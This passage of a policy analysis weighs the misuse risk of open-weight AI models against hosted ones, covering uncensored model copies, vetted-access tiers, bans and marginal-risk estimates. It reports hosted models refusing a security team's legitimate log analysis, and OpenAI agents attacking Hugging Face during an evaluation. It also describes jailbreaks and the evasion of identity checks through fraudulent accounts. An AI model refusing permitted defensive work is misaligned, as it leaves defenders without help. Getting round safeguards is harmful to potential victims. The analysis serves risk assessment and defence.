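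Repositories can also label models or take them down. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models in their collection as unsuitable for all audiences, and labelled files stay available. By the time a repository removes a model, others have usually copied it. People repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, often in formats that are easier to run at home, and post the results under other accounts or on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally. One of the busiest repackagers, an account called Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They say that copies of its 936 compressed models remain elsewhere.

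They conclude that removing the original does little to reduce supply, which seems right. Their figures suggest that removing compressed copies might do more, because three accounts produced 52% of them, while over a thousand people make uncensored models. The number of new applications built on uncensored models began to rise in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. This suggests that convenience affects how many people use these models, and that a service which stopped offering them would put off some casual users. Removal would hardly hinder a determined attacker, since compressing a model is routine and others could take over from the three accounts.

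### How far licence terms reach

Hugging Face has sometimes used a licence as its reason for taking a model down. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes a model fine-tuned to imitate the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff removed it on the ground that its political use broke a condition its builder had inherited from the licence of an earlier component.

A restriction on how a model may be used can only work if people can find it. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can. They mapped about a million links between parent models and derivatives among the 2.1 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They followed the descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions for up to ten steps and looked for public evidence of the same kind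 of restriction.

The share of models that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, roughly a third would still show one after two steps, such as one person fine-tuning a model and another compressing the result. Xu and colleagues also checked how often the public record was good enough to settle which terms applied. It was for 38% of models after one step, around half over the next few steps, and only 9% at the seventh.

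The seventh step affects few people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, attributes only 7% of them to models two or more derivations from the original. The loss at the first step matters much more. An obligation can still be legally binding when the paperwork is missing, but a host or an honest developer who wants to comply may be unable to find out what they agreed to.

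Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies for missing licences. In the first, the repository filled in a missing licence from the parent model. This worked only with near-complete enforcement, because the original model in many family trees has no stated terms to inherit. The second required every uploader to declare terms, and it worked with moderate enforcement. Either rule would improve the records, but criminals could still ignore the terms.

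Many licences impose no restrictions on use. Apache 2.0, the most common licence on Hugging Face, covers about two and a half times as many projects as the runner-up, according to RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache grants such broad rights that nobody can add use restrictions to it. Apertus combines an Apache licence with an acceptable-use policy, and its developers do not claim that their arrangements are legally sufficient. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licences change between datasets, models and applications, advises rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well. That is sensible advice for dealing with companies, but the risk of breaching a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a ransomware attack, who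 has already accepted worse legal risks.

### Which models criminals use

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Taken at face value, this would mean the risk from open weights is still mostly in the future.

The cases in the commentary come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware and steal credentials, and OpenAI described a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. No company has comparable records for a scammer who runs a Qwen model on his laptop, so he appears in the statistics only if the police seize the laptop or he makes a mistake that exposes him.

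Different detection rates can make the type of model criminals use less appear more often in documented cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use closed models in 100 schemes and open-weight models in 300. If providers catch one in five of the closed-model schemes, 20 become public. If investigators discover one in a hundred of the open-weight schemes, 3 become public. Closed models then account for 87% of documented cases but 25% of real ones. The published record would look much the same if criminals really did prefer closed models, so an analyst can't use it to determine which type they prefer.

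Better evidence would come from cases that somebody found without a provider's help. Images of child sexual abuse are one example, because investigators can find the images themselves. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. This is a serious exception to RUSI's finding, in an area where the evidence depends least on what providers can see. It doesn't settle the question for hacking or fraud, where criminals may have different needs. Text is also harder to trace, because people who run a model locally can strip out any marks that would identify its output, as Tse and colleagues point out. A recovered phishing email therefore may not show which model wrote it.

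Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Their classifier labelled 411 of them explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. One hacking assistant in the collection had 201 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. These findings show that people are building criminal tools on open weights and that some of those tools attract interest, but not whether anyone has used them successfully. Some of the stars may also come from security researchers.

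There are good reasons to think many criminals do prefer closed models. The best ones are more capable, they work in a browser, and they rarely refuse requests that look harmless, such as a scammer's request for a polite letter in German. These reasons may weaken as small open-weight models improve and providers check identities more strictly. If criminals move to local models in response, providers will report fewer cases, which will look like success until evidence from victims shows that the crimes have continued.

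## Estimating what controls on hosted models prevent

The risk added by releasing a model's weights, compared with hosting the same model, depends on how much misuse the provider's controls would prevent. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and 20 of them would succeed with a downloaded copy. Publishing the weights would add 20 successes if the controls were perfect and none if they were useless, so an analyst who starts from either extreme determines the result by assumption. The true figure is somewhere in between and varies with the attacker, since a passport check that deters a teenager may hardly slow an intelligence service.

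### What each control does to an attacker

| Control | Whom it stops | Whom it delays at most | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | People who won't give their real name | Anyone who can use another person's identity or account | The name of a customer who passes and later misuses the model |
| Vetted access | Nearly everyone without a verifiable security job | Groups that can pass for a security firm or break into one | Misuse by an approved organisation's staff, if the provider keeps records |
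| Filters | People who ask openly and give up | People who keep trying | Blocked attempts |
| Account monitoring | Nobody, until someone acts on it | Attackers who slow down to avoid notice | Sustained misuse, often after it has begun |
| Ban | People with one usable account | People who can open another or change models | Nothing new |
| Limit on use | People who need thousands of attempts and have one account | People who can spread the work over time or accounts | Accounts that keep reaching the limit |

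These controls depend heavily on one another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made twenty would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. If OpenAI closed their account after three attempts, the chance would fall to 23%, but they could start again with a new account unless an identity check made new accounts hard to get. Real attempts are not independent, a serious attack usually takes many useful answers, and OpenAI chose the test set and runs other filters around the model. The 91.5% refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers OpenAI stops.

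Anthropic checks identity for only "a few use cases", so many customers may never have to show ID. Its checks require the original document, not a photocopy or digital ID. The lone microbiologist from Zhang's profiles would probably pass, because he is who he claims to be. But he would also know that the company could identify him to the police, which might deter him.

Some attackers evade identity checks by using fraudulent accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said rival AI developers had used roughly 24,000 such accounts to copy Claude's abilities. This shows that banning one account, or capping its use, achieves little against an organisation that can open thousands. It is weak evidence about a lone terrorist, because those developers were companies with money and staff.

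In another case, criminals stole an AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have stopped them. Anthropic now requires members of its vetted programme to replace such keys at least every seven days. That rule would have cut the three weeks to at most one, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement.

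Filters have improved, but outside testers keep finding flaws in them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers before and after deployment. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release of its most capable hacking model. Later that month it put Fable 5 on general sale with new safeguards. These may well have been ready by then, but they had a very short track record.

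The evidence is thinnest for usage limits. These limits should matter most to the criminal group, which needs a hundred or more attempts within a week. The microbiologist, who asks a few questions a day, would probably never reach one.

An attacker may also use an open-weight model and a hosted one together, as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes.

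### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, because it feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security standards first. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

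By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. That is a considerable benefit, and attackers would have had the model during the same two months if it had been released for public download immediately. But Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, and Glasswing, with about 200 members, reached a tiny fraction of them.

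Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up larger schemes with several tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
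| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | At most 75 users, background checks, proof of past work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | At most 25 users, review together with the US government |
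| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Members need further approval to use the model on behalf of clients.

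OpenAI has kept Astra's hacking abilities under tighter control because it was the first model the company rated as Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterwards. According to OpenAI's later overview, Blue members still get the standard version of Astra, and only Red members get reduced refusals. An independent researcher cannot apply for Red, and therefore meets the same refusals on Astra as any other customer.

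The lower tier unlocks little offensive help, even on an older model. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* describes a test with requests on subjects such as bypassing authentication. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, 57.3%. An attacker who gained access to Blue by deception would therefore gain very little of this kind of help, but one who reached a specialised model would gain a lot, so an estimate of what vetting prevents has to state which tier it concerns.

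When vetting an organisation, Anthropic also considers whether somebody else could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access, according to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

Monitoring is the main check after approval. By default, customers using Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt, so Anthropic has no stored conversations from them to search if it later becomes suspicious. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on their own systems, where automated monitoring can still examine it.

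Hosts can also let customers use a model without prompting it. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. That seems right, though attackers can also use a list of flaws, so the safeguard relies on customers scanning only code they own. An open-weight release can't restrict access this way, because anyone with the weights can prompt the model directly.

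### What the bans show

The most detailed public evidence about monitoring comes from accounts that Anthropic has closed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each one for how much AI had helped and how much harm could follow. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

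Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at finding the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also selected these accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify. The figures do not show how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed.

Only 54 of the 832 had used Claude to move through a victim's network after breaking in. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers mostly use AI for preparation, such as writing malware. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic closed many accounts before the attackers got any further. The bans would then have prevented a good deal of harm, whereas if Guru and colleagues are right, the attackers may have carried on without Claude.

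In other cases the ban came after serious damage. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, chosen because they were notable rather than typical. An espionage group, whose operators included a Russian speaker, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals whom the company suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider. Closing their accounts cut off that access to Claude but couldn't recover the data.

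Five more cases in the report involve biological research for which Anthropic banned accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the work also had possible peaceful uses, so these were not proven weapons programmes. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got past regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. The first controls therefore failed, and monitoring caught the users later.

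All of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and only one misuse case of any kind, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging about the stronger controls, but few organisations had Mythos, Fable 5 had been on general sale for little more than two months of the period the report covers, and the report could not include misuse that nobody detected.

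### What the controls cost legitimate users

Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers, because defenders send far more requests. If one security request in a thousand is malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of the rest would block 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones out of every million.

During the July 2026 attack, hosted models refused to analyse the logs of Hugging Face's security team, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. With GLM-5.2, the team reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

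The attack is poor evidence of how well controls on customers work. The agents responsible were OpenAI's own, and they were taking part in an evaluation without its deployed cyber safeguards, as its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but OpenAI has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

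Other defenders had trouble similar to Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks and work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity.

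Vetted access reduces this problem for people who arrange it in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, the tier that covers incident response, within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and high demand has slowed reviews. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend, so a team that applied after discovering such an attack might not be approved until most of the damage was done. Even after approval, users can find permitted work blocked.

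Outside cybersecurity, safeguards may reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. The company attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity it publishes only the Mythos scores, so readers can't work out how much the safeguards limit an ordinary defender.

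### What nobody has measured

Published figures count accounts, requests and bans, but a risk estimate needs the number of attacks that the controls prevented. If controls stop a share s of would-be attackers, and a share m of those stopped get equally good help elsewhere, the controls prevent

s × (1 − m)

of the attacks. With s at 80% and m at 50%, they prevent 40%. No provider has published a good estimate of either number.

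Deterrence is the hardest part of s to observe, because people who never open an account leave no records. Providers could still learn something about it when they introduce identity checks. When Anthropic asks existing customers for a passport, some will abandon their accounts, mostly for innocent reasons such as privacy. If customers whom the classifiers had already flagged left much more often than others, the difference would suggest how many suspicious users the check drives away.

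Detection is easier to measure. A provider could pay outside testers to open accounts that imitate misuse, without telling the staff who look for it. If the staff caught 30 of 50 such accounts, the detection rate for that kind of misuse would be about 60%. If they banned 600 real accounts of the same kind in the same period, the true number of those accounts would probably be near 1,000, with a wide margin of error. Real attackers may hide better than testers, which would make the number higher.

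Several other figures should already be in providers' records, and they could publish them without describing any method of evasion:

- the time between an account's first harmful request and its ban, and how much help the user got in between
- the share of banned users who come back under another account
- the number of legitimate requests that filters block, for approved and ordinary customers separately
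- how many organisations apply for each vetted tier, how many the provider rejects, and how many later lose their access

No single company can observe movement to other models (m). Providers could compare records of banned users, with suitable privacy protections, and publish the proportion who appear at a competitor within a few months. That would still miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model on their own computer. Interviews with convicted offenders and evidence from seized devices could fill part of this gap if investigators routinely recorded which model a suspect had used and what they had tried before it.

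## Comparing the release with what attackers already have

If a provider turns someone away, that person may get the same help from a model that is already free to download. An analyst therefore has to compare a release with what attackers could do without it. The difference is the marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Marginal risk concerns society as a whole, so unlike uplift, which concerns one person, it also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well defenders respond.

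### Six steps for one browser attack

Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. A recent finding about GLM-5.3, the model whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks in August 2026, is a good test case for them. The finding concerns the period after a software maker has published a security fix but before users have received it. An attacker can then study the fix, identify the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

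The analyst first identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Here the attackers could be the five criminals from Zhang's profiles, who have up to a week and at least $50,000 and want to steal files from people with an out-of-date browser.

The next step is to establish the existing risk. People attacked unpatched software long before language models could help. Kapoor and colleagues note that attackers have long had tools for finding flaws automatically, and that sophisticated ones often use them. But Anthropic reports that turning a fix into a working attack used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original design). A well-funded intelligence agency could already hire such experts, so a capable open model would probably add less to the agency's abilities than to the criminals'.

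The third factor is existing defences. Browser makers regularly update their browsers and pay outsiders who report flaws. They also add several layers of protection, including a sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so an attacker often needs more than one flaw.

The analyst can find evidence of added risk in *Open-weight models*, a study published on 29 October by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. It reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the model worked by itself for 12 to 48 hours per attack. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on the victim's computer. The criminals could afford about fifty such attacks and would have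 time to prepare several.

The six successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because every attack also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, and the model might do much worse without that flaw. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

There is less evidence about real attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The forum posts show interest rather than successful use, and an open-source agent may well run on a hosted model.

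The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond. Epoch AI advises software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Proposals discussed under Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) include developing fixes in private and virtual patching, which blocks an attack before it reaches the faulty software. A browser maker can probably do most of this within months, but volunteers who maintain a small open-source program may find it much harder.

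Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in 2024 to the broader threat of automated flaw-finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. All three assumptions now need checking. For example, vetted defenders have the strongest models, but others may not, as Hugging Face found during the July attack.

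In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, because they knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at it with an open model. For the browser attack, the marginal risk in autumn 2026 was clearly higher, though how much higher depends on how many criminals would try it. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues had already found in 2024 that open models were causing demonstrated harm through sexualised images of real people made without consent, and that plausible defences looked weak.

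### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They found the analysis incomplete in six. The cybersecurity study, by Seger and colleagues in 2023, described the threat broadly as malware creation. It did not identify the attackers, report how common such attacks already were, or compare open models with web search or jailbroken closed models.

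Other studies had similar gaps. One on personalised phishing emails did not examine how well spam filters and operating systems already stop them. A study of disinformation showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that these studies could not by themselves establish an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

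Later work has supplied many of the missing comparisons. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a closed model and several open ones, and the novice trial that Zhang describes used internet search as its baseline. These results show what a model adds to capability, but converting a higher score into a number of additional victims also requires knowing how many attacks already happen and how many the existing defences stop.

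Researchers could estimate marginal risk better by recording how soon real attacks appear after each software fix. If the typical delay fell from twenty days to five soon after the release of a model such as GLM-5.3, and fell most for the kinds of software the model attacks best, that would be fairly good evidence that the release added risk. It would not be conclusive, because other models improve at the same time and investigators may get faster at spotting attacks.

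### How the baseline changes the answer

In the previous comparison of open and hosted release, 20 of 100 hypothetical people who want to misuse a model would succeed with a downloaded copy. The table uses the same figure and adds invented numbers for what they could do without the release.

| Baseline | Successes without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 18 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 17 | 3 |
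| Equally capable hosted model with good controls | 5 | 15 |
| Equally capable hosted model whose controls fail | 20 | 0 |

A developer could truthfully report that its model adds nothing, and a critic that it adds 18 successes, while agreeing about the model, because they have chosen different baselines.

CAISI assessed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking, but worse than the best closed models. Its release therefore added to the hacking capability available to attackers who could use only open models, but added very little for anyone who could already get unrestricted help from the best closed ones.

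Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 fully took over the target program in 4% of 100 difficult tasks, on which GLM-5.2 never succeeded. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was therefore a large advance on the previous open model and roughly equal, on ExploitBench, to a closed model. But Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available to only a few hundred organisations, so a criminal with no way into one of them could not have used it instead.

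(Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Epoch AI's results make it harder to dismiss the finding as competitive marketing.)

An attacker will normally use whichever option works best, so an analyst should consider every row of the table. If 17 people could succeed with an existing open-weight model, at least 17 could succeed without the new release, however good the controls on hosted models are. Publishing the weights would add at most 3 successes. The figure of 15 would apply only if there were no comparable open-weight model. Using the last row requires evidence that the controls fail for the attackers in question.

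If attackers already have better tools than web search, web search alone is the wrong baseline for a developer deciding whether to release one more model. It is more useful to a government considering a rule for all open-weight models, because the government needs to know how much those models together add to what attackers can do.

### When small increases add up

Comparing each release only with the last can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose a developer publishes any model that adds no more than three successes per 100 attackers to what existing open models allow. Ten releases could each meet that limit and together add thirty successes per 100 attackers.

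Scores from Epoch AI show how easily this could happen. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The table gives ECI scores for six leading open-weight models over eleven months.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points above previous row | Points above R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
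| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 |

The margins of error of neighbouring models overlap heavily, so a tester could have reported little or no clear improvement at each step. The margins of the first and last models do not overlap, and the total increase of 9.4 points is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. ECI does not measure danger, and the risk of misuse may have grown more slowly or in sudden jumps, but a tester could miss either kind of growth if each comparison looked harmless on its own.

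Defenders of the usual comparison can reply that attackers will keep the first five models even if the developer withholds the sixth, so it makes little sense to count the harm those five enable against the new release. Defences may also improve between releases, in which case the total risk grows by less than the sum of the increases from each release.

This reply is good when the decision concerns a single release, but poor for a developer planning a series or a government regulating an industry, because either can still affect later releases. Each release also becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Two companies could take turns publishing slightly stronger models, each citing the other's last release as proof that its own model added almost nothing.

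One remedy is for developers to compare every release over two years with what attackers could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The accumulated increase would then stay visible. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this, since it lets analysts choose baselines other than the present situation. However, a later model could fail the comparison even if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from rival models, and blocking it would make nobody safer.

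A cumulative limit would cap the total increase after that date. If the cap were ten additional successes per 100 attackers, three releases that each added three successes would pass, but a fourth like them would not. A developer could adopt such a limit for its own models. For an industry-wide limit, a regulator would have to decide who may use the allowance, or companies would have to agree on it, and a developer in another country might ignore the limit.

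Developers could publish two figures for every release: the increase in what attackers can do compared with the best existing open model, and the increase since a fixed date. The first figure is the better guide to whether withholding the release would help. The second is more useful to hospitals, software makers and governments, who have to defend against the total increase regardless of which company contributed what.

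### How far open models trail closed ones

A baseline also goes out of date. An open-weight model that would be a major advance today may be unremarkable in six months, so analysts try to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Recent estimates range from four to ten months, mainly because they are based on different abilities and methods.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
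| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Independent analysis of 17 benchmarks | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that model. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months. Requiring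 the open model's main score to be higher gives a lag of six months.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

The independent analysis supports the concern about public benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. This lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train on, as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from the testing. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly, which would make open models look further behind than they are.

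*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how far two open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

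The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can check his results may therefore prefer a weaker open model, since he could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The independent analysis found that the gap across many abilities had been widening since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both could be right, because AISI's figures cover only hacking. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own hacking index, but its method differs from AISI's, so the two figures don't show that the gap has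 widened again.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly reproduced that jump on ExploitBench about four months later, at least in Anthropic's tests. A planning range of four to seven months therefore seems reasonable for hacking, though open models might match a particular skill sooner. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so this range should not go into a biology threat model.

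### What a head start is worth

If an equivalent open model is coming anyway, releasing one now brings the harm forward. Let h be the number of extra attacks per month that the model makes possible, and d the number of months until somebody else would have released its equal. The release then adds roughly

h × d

attacks. With ten extra attacks a month, a model that arrives five months early adds 50, and one that arrives two weeks early adds about 5. If no equivalent is coming, the extra attacks continue for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

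The open–closed lag is a reasonable estimate of d only for a developer considering releasing the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones. Most open-weight developers are further behind and have close rivals. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 only 13 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.1, and it scored higher on ECI. If only general ability matters, withholding GLM-5.1 would have delayed attackers by less than two weeks. But Moonshot could have made the same argument about Z.ai's next model, so developers may all release their models because each expects the others to.

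Delay doesn't always reduce total harm. A scam that continues month after month will have fewer victims if it starts later. But an attacker who wants to exploit a particular set of unpatched flaws may do the same damage whenever the model is released, unless defenders have fixed them by then. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders with access to the strongest closed models, and how much it helps depends on how they use it.

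Mozilla has probably used that time better than most. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* describes how Mozilla used its restricted access to the model to fix flaws before attackers could find them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that cheap flaw-finding helps defenders in the long run, because attackers have depended on rare bugs that took months of costly human work to find. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees, as long as defenders can fix the flaws and get the updates to users quickly.

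Epoch AI's experiment tested that condition about six months later, and Firefox did not meet it. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, but GLM-5.3 could still attack every release between 17 September and 26 October, partly by using fixes that had not yet reached users. The earlier work may well have prevented other attacks. Developers can use a head start to find and fix flaws, but users are still exposed if the updates arrive late.

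Withholding a model also delays defenders who cannot get vetted access to a closed one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points matter when estimating d. A browser maker with its own security team can do a lot in five months, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year may not install any fixes before the open model arrives.

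## A worked comparison of hosted and open release

An analyst can estimate who can use a model, how much it would help them and what they could use instead, then combine the answers in one calculation. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much a comparison of hosted and open release depends on each answer.

For each group of attackers, let N be the number of attacks they attempt in a year, a the chance that an attacker gets sustained use of the model without safeguards, and u the amount by which such use raises an attempt's chance of success. Then

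extra successful attacks per year = the sum over all groups of N × a × u.

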